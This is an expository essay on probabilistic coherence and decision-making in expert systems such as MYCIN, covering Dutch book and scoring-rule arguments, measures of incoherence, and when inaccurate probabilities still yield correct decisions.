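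Heckerman suggested a different reason, that MYCIN's performance may not have depended much on careful handling of uncertainty. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about programs with longer chains. If Adams was right, MYCIN's certainty factors stayed fairly close to the correct values, and longer chains should make the advice worse. If Heckerman was right, the certainty factors could have been far off without changing the treatment MYCIN recommended, and longer chains might not matter.

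Algebra alone cannot show which of them is right, because it identifies the conditions under which a step is exact but not how large the error is when a condition fails. That error may be 0.01 or 0.9. Van der Gaag states that the analysis covered neither the size of the errors nor whether the conditions hold in practice. The algebra does rule out the most generous version of the conjecture, that short chains and simple hypotheses are enough by themselves. The jelly-bean problem has three simple hypotheses and a chain of one step, and the rules still return 0 for something that is certain. How often MYCIN faced problems of that kind depends on which findings occur together in real infections.

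## What theorems say incoherence costs

Two theorems address a question that the algebra of certainty factors leaves open, which is what harm incoherence does. The first shows that an opponent can make anyone who bets on incoherent beliefs lose money whatever happens. The second shows that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Both theorems are correct, but they guarantee less than they seem to.

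### The Dutch book

Suppose a bettor gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. She regards 0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, and for a bet that pays 1 if it is false. If an opponent sells her both, she pays 1.20 and collects 1, because exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 0.20. If her probabilities were 0.4 and 0.4, the opponent would buy both bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet is fair on its own by the bettor's probabilities, and that the loss comes only from the combination.

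The method works against any incoherence. The physician in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.5 to *Pseudomonas*, 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.7 to "one or the other". An opponent sells her the first two bets for 0.90 and buys the third from her for 0.70. If either organism is the cause, she collects 1 and pays out 1, and if neither is, no bet pays, so she loses 0.20 in every case. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti also proved the converse, that coherent prices never allow a sure loss.

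*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states two of the assumptions the Dutch book argument needs. Someone with degree of belief p in a claim should pay p × S for a bet that returns S if the claim is true, and someone who should pay X for one bet and Y for another should pay X + Y for the two together. The bettor must also be willing to buy and sell each bet at the same price, and an opponent must offer her the right combination of bets. The opponent needs to know her prices but nothing about the claim.

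Each assumption can fail. A person who would pay 0.60 for either bet may well refuse to pay 1.20 for both once she notices that together they return 1. MYCIN never sold bets, and a hospital treating infections faces no opponent who combines bets against it. The loss of 0.20 is therefore a poor estimate of what an incoherent program will lose in use. It is better evidence that the bettor's valuations are inconsistent, since she values a certain payment of 1 at 1.20 when it comes in two parts.

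### Accuracy dominance

The accuracy argument involves no opponent. It penalizes each probability by its squared distance from the truth, as the Brier score does, and adds up the penalties. If the bettor assigns 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Assigning 0.5 to each gives a total of 0.50 either way. The bettor can therefore be sure, without learning anything about the claim, that the second pair would score better than the first, and the second pair is said to dominate the first.

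De Finetti proved the general result for this squared penalty. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that his betting argument and his scoring argument lead to the same concept of coherence. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she reports the probability she holds. The squared penalty is proper. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. The unsquared gap is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, 0.47 if she reports 0.65, and 0.40 if she reports 1.

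The theorem has two parts and covers any finite list of statements:

- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible case.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible case.

The proof is geometric. A forecast for n statements is a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with coordinates of 0 or 1, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. Together they form a shape without dents, such as a line segment or a triangle, and any incoherent forecast lies outside it. Under the squared penalty, a forecast's score is its squared distance from the point for the actual outcome. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every outcome's point and lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance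 moved. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the penalty falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50. For other proper rules, a different measure of separation replaces squared distance. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the result.

For the physician's three numbers, the nearest coherent values are 0.433, 0.333 and 0.767, and the penalties are:

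| Actual cause | Her numbers | Nearest coherent values |
|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas* | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| *E. coli* | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| Another organism | 0.900 | 0.887 |

The correction changes all three numbers by the same amount because the geometry contains no information about which one is wrong. If the physician just added incorrectly, she should raise 0.7 to 0.9 and leave the other two alone. That repair scores 1.22 if another organism is the cause, so it doesn't dominate her original forecast, but it is the one her evidence supports.

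### Lindley's argument against rival schemes

In 1982, the British statistician Dennis Lindley used scoring rules to argue against the alternatives to probability. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) reconstructs his argument. Lindley let people express uncertainty with numbers on any scale, and he did not require the scoring rule to be proper. He assumed that the rule is smooth, that penalties for separate statements add up, and that only one number is acceptable for a certain truth and only one other number for a certain falsehood. He also assumed that nobody should use a set of numbers that another set dominates.

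Write f(x, 1) for the penalty on the number x if the statement is true, f(x, 0) for the penalty if it is false, and f′ for the slope of the penalty as x changes. Lindley proved that undominated numbers always turn into probabilities under the transformation

P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1))

For the squared penalty, the slopes are 2x and −2(1 − x), so P(x) = x and the numbers must already be probabilities. For a cubed penalty, P(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²). If three organisms are equally likely, the best number for each is 0.414, which the formula converts to 1/3. The three numbers add to 1.24, so they are incoherent, yet no other numbers dominate them under this rule. Raising the exponent from 2 to just 2.01 moves the best total from 1 to about 1.005.

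Lindley concludes that a scheme attaching one number to each statement is either dominated or a version of probability on another scale, which is weaker than requiring coherence. Predd and colleagues complain that this change of scale "clouds the interpretation" of the theorem. Molinari describes two interpretations. If only the ranking of beliefs matters, the change of scale is harmless. If the numbers themselves matter, the theorem shows how much one must assume about scoring before coherence follows.

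Lindley himself drew a much stronger conclusion. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged builders of expert systems with the claim that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better. He supported this claim with examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions. Lindley (1990) referred to "the inevitability of probability".

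The 1982 theorem counts against some of the rival rules. In the earlier meningitis example, the fuzzy minimum rule gave 0.5 to an impossibility. Replacing that 0.5 with 0 lowers the squared penalty by 0.25, whatever the patient has. Certainty factors also fail if they are degrees of belief. Without evidence, MYCIN gives each hypothesis a factor of 0, whether there are two exclusive hypotheses or ten, and no single transformation can turn 0 into both 1/2 and 1/10. But MYCIN's designers defined the factor as a change in belief, and the theorem does not cover measures of change. It also does not cover Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses two numbers for each statement.

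### Coherent forecasts that do worse

Some coherent forecasts, such as the nearest one, dominate a given incoherent forecast, but others can score worse than it does. Suppose a forecast assigns probabilities to a claim and its negation. If the claim is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 gets a penalty of 1.62, about three times the 0.52 of the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6. If the claim is false, the coherent pair gets only 0.02, while the incoherent pair still gets 0.52. The coherent pair therefore has the lower average penalty only if such claims are true less than about 31% of the time, and no theorem about coherence can establish how often they are true.

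A correction that is sure to help may still be the wrong one to make. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek describes Joshua, who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time but gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, would cut his penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. His evidence, however, supports 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. That pair's penalty is 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but its expected penalty is only 0.32. Konek cites the philosopher Jim Joyce, who argued that Joshua should not adopt 0.5 and 0.5 just because doing so is sure to lower his penalty.

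Konek then offers Joshua a choice. Option F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while option G loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the true chances, F is worth 3.8 and G is worth 4.6. If Joshua works from his 0.2 for heads, he picks G. After the correction to 0.5, he picks F, the worse option, even though he is now coherent and guaranteed to be more accurate. But his incoherence could also have led him to F, because he would have picked it from the start if he had worked from his 0.2 for tails.

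Konek still thinks that dominance matters for action, provided many decisions are considered together. Suppose we score a degree of belief by how far the choices it recommends fall short of the best available, averaged over all the yes-or-no decisions a person might face. Levinstein explains that this average behaves like an accepted measure of inaccuracy. The dominance theorem then applies, so for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is sure to have a smaller average shortfall. The guarantee holds only if the average gives some weight to decisions at every possible threshold. A program that makes the same few kinds of decision every day may never face the ones where its incoherent numbers lead to worse choices.

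### Degrees of incoherence

Hardly anyone's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so it is useful to tell slight incoherence from gross incoherence. The size of the sure loss isn't enough, because an opponent can double it by doubling the stakes. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) therefore divide the loss by what the incoherent bettor puts up, which gives the rate of loss, or by what the opponent puts up, which gives the rate of profit. If the bettor assigns probability 0.6 to both an event and its complement, and the stake on each is 1, the bettor puts up 1.20 and the opponent 0.80, so the sure loss of 0.20 gives rates of 1/6 and 1/4. The three also applied the idea to testing hypotheses at a fixed significance level, a respected statistical practice, and found it incoherent to some degree.

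Another approach measures incoherence as a forecast's distance from the nearest coherent forecast, in the units of a chosen scoring rule. This distance equals the largest improvement in score that any rival forecast can guarantee. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) studied how such measures relate to accuracy.

| Numbers for a claim and its negation | Sure loss on two unit bets | Rate of loss | Rate of profit | Guaranteed gain in accuracy |
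|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4.00 | 0.32 |

For nearly coherent people the guaranteed losses are tiny, and the loss in accuracy shrinks faster than the loss from betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moving from credences of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation to 0.51 in both makes the sure betting loss ten times smaller and the guaranteed gain in accuracy from becoming coherent a hundred times smaller.

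The rate of profit an opponent can secure against an incoherent bookmaker depends on the individual prices as well as their total. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999), a bookmaker prices three exclusive possibilities at 0.5 each, or at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5. An opponent can secure a rate of profit of 1/3 against the first set. Against the second, the opponent can secure 3/7 by using only the two overpriced possibilities.

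The same work gives incoherent people a reason to use Bayes' theorem. Suppose the three prices are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone asks for the price of the second possibility conditional on the first being false. Bayes' theorem gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and this price never increases the opponent's rate of profit. However, any price from about 0.43 to 0.71 would be just as safe, whereas a coherent bookmaker's only safe price is the Bayesian one. The result is mildly reassuring about PROSPECTOR, which applied Bayes' theorem to experts' inconsistent estimates, although the proof covers a simpler kind of inconsistency.

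De Bona and Staffel found that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, even if some incoherence remains. Under the squared penalty, one of these is moving straight towards the nearest coherent forecast. But a lower degree of incoherence does not by itself mean greater accuracy. Moving halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 takes Joshua to 0.35 and 0.35, while moving halfway to the true chances takes him to 0.2 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.7 and are equally incoherent, but the first has an expected penalty of 0.545 and the second 0.41.

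Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects to using these measures to judge how rational people are. Two people with incoherent beliefs about a coin's bias toss it once and update by Bayes' theorem. The less incoherent person can become the more incoherent one if the coin lands tails, but not if it lands heads, so the judgment of who is more rational depends on luck. Babic does not rescale the updated beliefs to add up to 1, because that would erase the incoherence under study. The example relies on this choice, which is disputable. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard updating rule isn't defined for incoherent starting beliefs.

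It is safer to use these measures to set a minimum for a forecast's error. The correct probabilities are coherent, so a forecast must be at least as far from them as it is from the nearest coherent values. For example, someone who gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.9 to its negation is wrong by at least 0.4 about at least one of them. If the two numbers add up to 1, the error could be any size.

### Rejecting bets and scores

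In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) accepts betting as a way to give meaning to degrees of belief but denies that a person must have one price for both buying and selling a bet. He calls this assumption the "Bayesian dogma of precision". If she knows only that an urn contains coloured balls, no exact price for a bet on "the first ball is red" seems right. A cautious person might buy the bet at 0.4 or less and sell it at 0.6 or more. If she sets the same limits for a bet on the negation, no opponent can make a Dutch book against her. The two prices of 0.6 would be incoherent if she were willing to buy both bets at them, but she is only willing to sell.

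Walley's position is not a defense of certainty factors. He rates MYCIN well on ease of assessment and computation, but poorly on consistency, the meaning of its numbers and the justification of its rules.

Critics of the scoring argument question its premises more than its mathematics. Molinari lists objections to the idea that accuracy is all that matters in a belief, since fit with the evidence may matter too. He also lists objections to the choice of acceptable scoring rules. He replies to the first group that accuracy is clearly the main goal in some settings, such as weather forecasting. *Scoring rules*, a chapter on attempts to derive probability from accuracy, argues that every such proof hides probability among its premises. The definition of a proper rule lends some support to this charge. In that definition, a forecaster's expected penalty is calculated by giving weight p to the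 claim being true and 1 − p to its being false. This assumes that her beliefs in the claim and its negation add up to 1, which is not true of the bettor with 0.6 and 0.6.

People who reject the arguments from bets and scores must still answer one from the physicist Richard Cox. *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) brought it to researchers in artificial intelligence. Cox started from properties we might expect any measure of belief to have, including that a single number represents each belief, that logically equivalent statements get equal belief, and that belief in "A and B" depends on belief in A and on belief in B given A. Together, the properties imply that the measure is a probability or an increasing transformation of one, so every rival scheme must give up at least one of them. The fuzzy minimum rule gives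 up the last, because it uses belief in B alone instead of belief in B given A. Dempster-Shafer theory gives up another, because it lets people withhold belief from a well-defined statement. Cox's argument does not prove these choices wrong, but it identifies which properties their defenders must justify giving up.

The builders of expert systems had a more practical reply. Wise and Henrion stress that the proofs are prescriptive, meant to show that people could not do better than to follow probability, not to describe how they reason. But both theorems compare an incoherent forecast with a corrected one without counting the work of correcting it. Walley notes that merely checking whether a set of probabilities and independence judgments is coherent means determining whether a system of linear and quadratic equations has a solution. A builder could accept every theorem here and still leave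 incoherent numbers uncorrected if correcting them would rarely change a treatment.

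## Why a decision can survive a wrong probability

A probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but a physician deciding whether to treat has only two options, so many different probabilities lead to the same choice. An error in the probability changes that choice only if it moves the probability across the threshold where the better option changes. How much protection this gives depends on the losses at stake and on what else the physician uses the probability for.

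### The threshold and the regret

Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs F (a false alarm), that failing to treat a sick one costs M (a miss), and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and no treatment has an expected loss of pM. Treatment is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

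The right-hand side is the decision threshold, t. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1, and the physician should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 0.1, even if that patient is probably healthy.

Now suppose the correct probability is p but the physician works from a reported number q. If p and q lie on the same side of t, she makes the right choice and the error costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, she loses the difference between the two expected losses:

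regret = |pM − (1 − p)F| = |p − t| × (F + M)

The reported number does not appear in this formula. Once q is on the wrong side, it makes no difference how far over it is. And because t then lies between p and q, the regret can never exceed |p − q| × (F + M). With modest stakes, a small error can therefore cause only a cheap mistake. With large stakes it can cause an expensive one:

| F | M | Threshold | Reported | Correct | Error | Regret |
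|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 4 |

In the last row, the expected loss is 4.995 without treatment and 0.995 with it. The error in this row is about one-ninth the size of the 0.04 error in the row above, but it adds twenty times as much expected loss, while the largest error, 0.78, adds none. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, would rank the seriousness of these three reports in the opposite order.

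Squared error matches regret only on average over many kinds of decision, as in Konek's argument. If F + M is fixed at 1 and t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average regret is (p − q)²/2.

### When the wording decides

An incoherent forecaster has more than one probability for the same event to compare with the threshold. Suppose a physician gives 0.6 to "this patient has an infection" and 0.6 to "this patient does not have an infection". A colleague who asks about infection gets a probability of 0.6, but one who asks about its absence subtracts the answer from 1 and infers that the probability of infection is 0.4.

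Both colleagues treat the patient if the threshold is below 0.4, and neither does if it is above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, whether the patient is treated depends only on how the question was worded. The threshold falls in this range only if a miss is between two-thirds and one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

In general, if the claim gets probability a and its negation gets b, the band lies between a and 1 − b, and its width is the amount by which a + b differs from 1. Here the width is 0.2, which is also the amount the opponent in the Dutch book could win on two unit bets. When the threshold falls inside the band, the two wordings lead to opposite acts, so one of them leads to the worse act unless the correct probability equals the threshold exactly, which would make the acts equally good.

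The position of the band matters at least as much as its width. If the treatment threshold for a dangerous infection is 0.1, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't affect the decision, because the physician treats under either wording. Probabilities of 0.05 for the infection and 0.80 for its absence are less incoherent, since their sum is only 0.15 short of 1. But their band runs from 0.05 to 0.20, which includes the threshold, so whether the patient gets treated depends on the wording.

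Outside the band, the wording does not affect the decision, but the decision can still be wrong. A coherent forecaster who gives an event probability 0.9 and its complement 0.1 has no band. If the event's correct probability is 0.3, she chooses the wrong act at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9.

### Twenty findings and three diseases

An internally incoherent inference scheme can also produce numbers that look coherent. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* describes an example with three mutually exclusive and initially equally likely hypotheses, here diseases A, B and C. Each finding occurs in 80% of patients with A, 60% with B and 20% with C. The patient has many such findings, which are conditionally independent given the disease.

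Simple Bayes is exact in this case. Each finding multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.8/0.6, so after twenty findings the odds are about 315 to 1.

Odds-likelihood updating compares each disease with its own negation. For A, the finding's frequency without the disease is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2. For B the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and for C it is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. Each finding therefore counts in favour of both A and B. The resulting numbers add up to more than 1, so the program divides each by their total:

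| Findings | Simple Bayes: A, B | Odds-likelihood before rescaling: A, B | After rescaling: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.808, 0.192 | 0.941, 0.554 | 0.629, 0.370 |
| 10 | 0.947, 0.053 | 0.998, 0.756 | 0.569, 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.997, 0.003 | 1.000, 0.950 | 0.513, 0.487 |

The error comes from using 0.5 as the probability of each finding under "not B". That value is right for the first finding, when A and C are equally likely. After several findings C is very unlikely, so "not B" almost certainly means A, and the probability of the next finding under "not B" is close to 0.8. From then on, each finding should lower the probability of B, but the scheme raises it because it still uses 0.5. Johnson's theorem rules out an exact result for a scheme like this one, and the table shows how large the error can become.

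A physician who treats only the most likely disease loses nothing, because A is the most likely under both methods however many findings there are. Suppose instead that she also treats B whenever its probability exceeds 0.1, because missing it means a loss of 9 and treating it needlessly a loss of 1. From the eighth finding on, the correct probability of B is below 0.1, but the scheme's probability never falls that low, so she keeps treating B. After twenty findings the regret is (0.1 − 0.003) × 10, or about 0.97, which is nearly the full loss from a needless treatment.

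After rescaling, the numbers add up to 1, so checking only the output for coherence will not reveal this failure. No threshold on the scheme's number can separate the patients who need treatment for B from those who don't, because between the fifth finding and the twentieth that number rises from 0.37 to 0.49 while the correct probability of B falls from 0.19 to 0.003.

In the limit, simple Bayes gives A a probability of 1, and the rescaled scheme gives A and B one half each. Heckerman expects this flattening wherever a large body of evidence clearly favors one hypothesis. But in his medical test of the two methods, it did not measurably harm the choice of diagnosis.

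### Picking the likelier class

Much of the mathematical work on harmless errors concerns simple Bayes used as a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several classes. The usual penalty is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With two classes, this sets F = M = 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, give an example in which the correct probability of a class is 0.51 and simple Bayes returns 0.99. Simple Bayes still chooses the best label despite the terrible estimate. They prove that, with two classes, simple Bayes is optimal for a case exactly when the class it rates higher is also the more probable one. They add that this condition holds in half of the space of possible values. That is a weak guarantee, since one would expect the same from estimates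 unrelated to the truth.

A more informative example involves double counting. Suppose two classes are equally common and a program sees three findings A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A and C is independent of A within each class. Let p be the probability of the positive class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. A correct program ignores B and chooses the positive class when q > 1 − p. Simple Bayes counts A twice and chooses the positive class when

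q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, the correct cut-off for q is 0.3 and the simple Bayes cut-off is 0.155. If q is 0.6, simple Bayes gives a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.78 but still picks the right class. If q is 0.2, it gives 0.58 instead of 0.37 and picks the wrong class. Over all combinations of p and q, the two rules disagree in slightly less than a tenth of the area, and only where A and C favor opposite classes. So even a blatant violation of independence leads to wrong decisions mainly when the evidence conflicts.

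Domingos and Pazzani also tested simple Bayes on 28 public data sets, training it on a random two-thirds of each and repeating this twenty times. It averaged 79.1% correct, against 77.2% for C4.5, a leading program for building decision trees, and beat C4.5 on 19 data sets and lost on 9. Simple Bayes did well even when the features were not independent. In a set of hepatitis records, more than half of the features depended noticeably on some other feature, yet simple Bayes scored 85.3% and C4.5 scored 79.2%. Across the data sets, the average degree of dependence was almost useless for predicting which program would do better.

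Simple Bayes also clearly failed on some problems, such as chess endgames, where it got 88.0% right and C4.5 got 99.2%. When features are categories rather than measurements, simple Bayes adds up a fixed weight for each one (the logarithm of a probability), so it cannot learn classes that no weighted sum can separate. It also fails on some classes that a weighted sum can separate. For example, if a case is positive when at least 8 of 25 features are present, simple Bayes, trained on every possible case, also labels cases with 6 or 7 features as positive. Adding a constant to one class's score, which amounts to moving the threshold, fixes this. The study left situations where one kind of error is worse than another to future work, so its results don't cover a physician who must treat at a probability of 0.1 or 0.001.

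Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explains why a badly biased estimate can still classify well, and what can go wrong. He starts from the same threshold and finds that a choice on the wrong side of it adds |2p − 1| to the error rate, which is the regret formula with F = M = 1. He then asks how often a program's estimate will fall on the wrong side when it varies with the training data.

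Suppose the correct probability is 0.9 and the estimate averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across training sets. If the estimates are normally distributed, as Friedman assumes, about 16% of training sets lead to the wrong label. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 2%, although the average estimate is still wrong by 0.3. Reducing the variation helps only if the average estimate is on the correct side of 0.5. If the estimate instead averages 0.45, about 69% of training sets lead to the wrong label, and halving the standard deviation raises this to 84%.

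His simulations show how easily that condition can fail. They use a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates the probability of a class as its share among the most similar past cases. Averaging over many cases pulls every estimate towards the overall frequency of the class. With twenty inputs, only one of them informative, and 12,800 training cases, Friedman compared two versions of the same problem:

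| | Classes equally common | One class three times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error of the probabilities | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| Lowest error rate of the labels | 1.3% | 10.5% |
| Lowest error rate after subtracting 0.25 from each estimate | not needed | 1.6% |

The probabilities were about equally poor in both versions. With equal classes, the estimates were pulled towards 0.5, which is also the decision threshold, so they moved closer to it without crossing it. With unequal classes, they were pulled towards 0.75, and many that should have been below 0.5 ended up above it. Subtracting 0.25 corrected most of the resulting errors, even though it would make any estimate below 0.25 negative and therefore invalid as a probability. But the right correction depends on the problem. In another simulation, the same subtraction produced worse labels than no correction.

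Friedman believes that simple Bayes estimates usually err towards the average. Double counting instead pushes estimates towards 0 or 1. When classes are equally common and the threshold is 0.5, either distortion can leave most labels unchanged. When the threshold is close to 0 or 1, a shift in the wrong direction can reverse the decision in a large share of cases.

### Flat maxima and rough weights

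Even a program that does cross the threshold often loses little. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, noticed this in laboratory experiments where psychologists paid people for correct judgments to push them towards the best strategy. But the expected payment hardly changes near the best strategy, so people had little reason to find it. Winterfeldt and Edwards call this a flat maximum and remark that researchers had rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

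The flatness follows from the regret formula. If someone acts above a cut-off c instead of the correct threshold t, she goes wrong only when the probability lies between c and t, and most of those mistakes are cheap because p is close to t. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average loss is

(F + M) × (c − t)² / 2

so halving the error in the cut-off reduces the loss to a quarter. Suppose a correct answer pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The best cut-off, 0.5, earns 0.75 per case on average. A cut-off of 0.25 or 0.75 earns 0.6875, which is only 8% less.

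How small that is depends on what it is compared with. The same shift raises the share of wrong answers from 25% to 31.25%, an increase of a quarter. The loss also depends on the stakes. With F = M = 1, a cut-off that is too high by 0.25 loses 0.0625 per case. With F = 1 and M = 999, it loses 31.25 per case, compared with an unavoidable average loss of about 0.5. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the percentage loss unchanged, as Winterfeldt and Edwards point out, but making misses much worse than false alarms changes it.

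The harm from a poor cut-off also depends on the distribution of cases. If most cases are very clear, few fall between the two cut-offs. If most are close to the threshold, many fall between them, but each mistake does little harm. Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that a poor cut-off does the most harm in tasks of moderate difficulty. Their analysis covers distortions that act like a shifted cut-off, so it doesn't apply to the twenty-finding example, where the scheme's number rises as the correct probability falls.

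A similar flatness protects models that add up evidence with rough weights. The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model improper if its weights come from intuition, from a random draw or from simply treating all variables alike, instead of from a statistical fit. One of his examples concerns 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois, whose first-year grades 80 other students tried to predict from ten measures such as test scores and peer ratings. The correlations between predictions and actual grades were:

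| Method | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| Average human judge | 0.33 |
| Random weights with the correct signs | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.57 |
| Best possible weights for these cases | 0.69 |

Random weights beat the judges, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones, though not always. Fitted weights did better at predicting whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis, reaching 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

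Different weights work about equally well because they produce similar scores. If X and Y are unrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though Y's weight relative to X's is four times as large in the first score as in the second. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93, but if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50. A wrong sign is worse still, since X + 2Y and X − 2Y have a correlation of −0.6 when X and Y are unrelated.

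Dawes therefore requires the modeller to choose relevant variables, know which direction each one points and put them all on a common scale. Higher values of each variable must predict a higher outcome whatever the values of the others, and the variables should not be negatively correlated. Jelly beans of two colours violate the condition on direction, because whether a black bean is evidence for the first jar depends on the colour of the bean before it.

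These results apply fairly directly to MYCIN. If a certainty factor represents a likelihood ratio, as Heckerman proposed, then combining factors for one hypothesis means adding the logarithms of the ratios. An expert who rates a finding at 0.8 instead of 0.7 has chosen a slightly wrong weight in a linear model. As long as the expert gets the signs right and the findings don't interact, the ranking of patients by that hypothesis should stay much the same even with a good deal of such imprecision.

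However, the evidence is about ranking. Critics had objected that correlations ignore how much harm different errors do. Dawes replied that most social choices, such as admitting the best students to a fixed number of places, are comparative and require only a good ranking. That is a fair answer for admissions, but it doesn't work for a hospital that treats everyone above a 2% risk, because two scores can rank patients identically and still place different numbers of them above 2%.

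Insensitivity is convenient where a ranking is enough. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it lets builders choose a system that is cheap to develop and easy to use, since its statistical performance will differ little from that of its rivals. MYCIN's team made a similar argument for a calculus with one number per rule.

### Products, sums and sequences

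All of these protections work by using the probability in a single comparison and then discarding its size. If a program uses it in further calculations, any error in the probability carries into the results.

Errors that are harmless separately can produce a wrong decision when probabilities are multiplied, because errors in the same direction compound. Suppose an engineer estimates that each of ten independent parts will work with a probability of 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.99. If she replaces any part below 0.9, the error doesn't affect her decision. But the machine needs all ten parts, so the correct probability that it works is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, while her estimates give 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. If running a faulty machine causes a loss of 4 and leaving a sound one idle causes a loss of 1, she should run it when the probability that it works is above 0.8. She leaves it idle, with a regret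 of 0.52. The same arithmetic supports Adams's emphasis on short chains. If each step overstates its factor by 10%, two steps overstate the conclusion by 21%, and ten steps overstate it by 159%.

Adding probabilities creates a similar problem. Suppose a patient may have at most one of five serious diseases, each with a correct probability of 0.01 and a reported probability of 0.03. The physician treats a disease only if its probability exceeds 0.1, so she rightly treats none of them. A scan could detect any of the five, and she orders it if their combined probability exceeds 0.1. The correct total is 0.05 but the reported total is 0.15, so she orders a scan she should have skipped. Random errors would partly cancel in the sum, but these add up because the scheme that produced them is biased.

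Probabilities that add up to more than 1 distort sums of losses in another way. In the three-disease example, the numbers for A and B after twenty findings were 1.000 and 0.950 before rescaling. A harm that occurs under either disease would count almost twice in an expected loss, while a fixed cost, such as the price of a drug, would count once. The physician would then spend too much to avoid the harm, even if she had ranked the diseases correctly.

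In a sequence of decisions, a probability that is accurate enough for one step may be too inaccurate for the next. The physician with F = 1 and M = 9 treats above 0.1, so if the correct probability is 0.05 and the reported one is 0.01, she rightly withholds treatment. Now suppose she can first order a perfect test that adds 0.2 to her loss. Testing is better than doing nothing if 9p > 0.2, and better than treating at once if 1 − p > 0.2, so she should test when p is between about 0.022 and 0.8. The correct probability is in that range, but the reported one is below it, so she skips a test that would have reduced her expected loss from 0.45 to 0.2.

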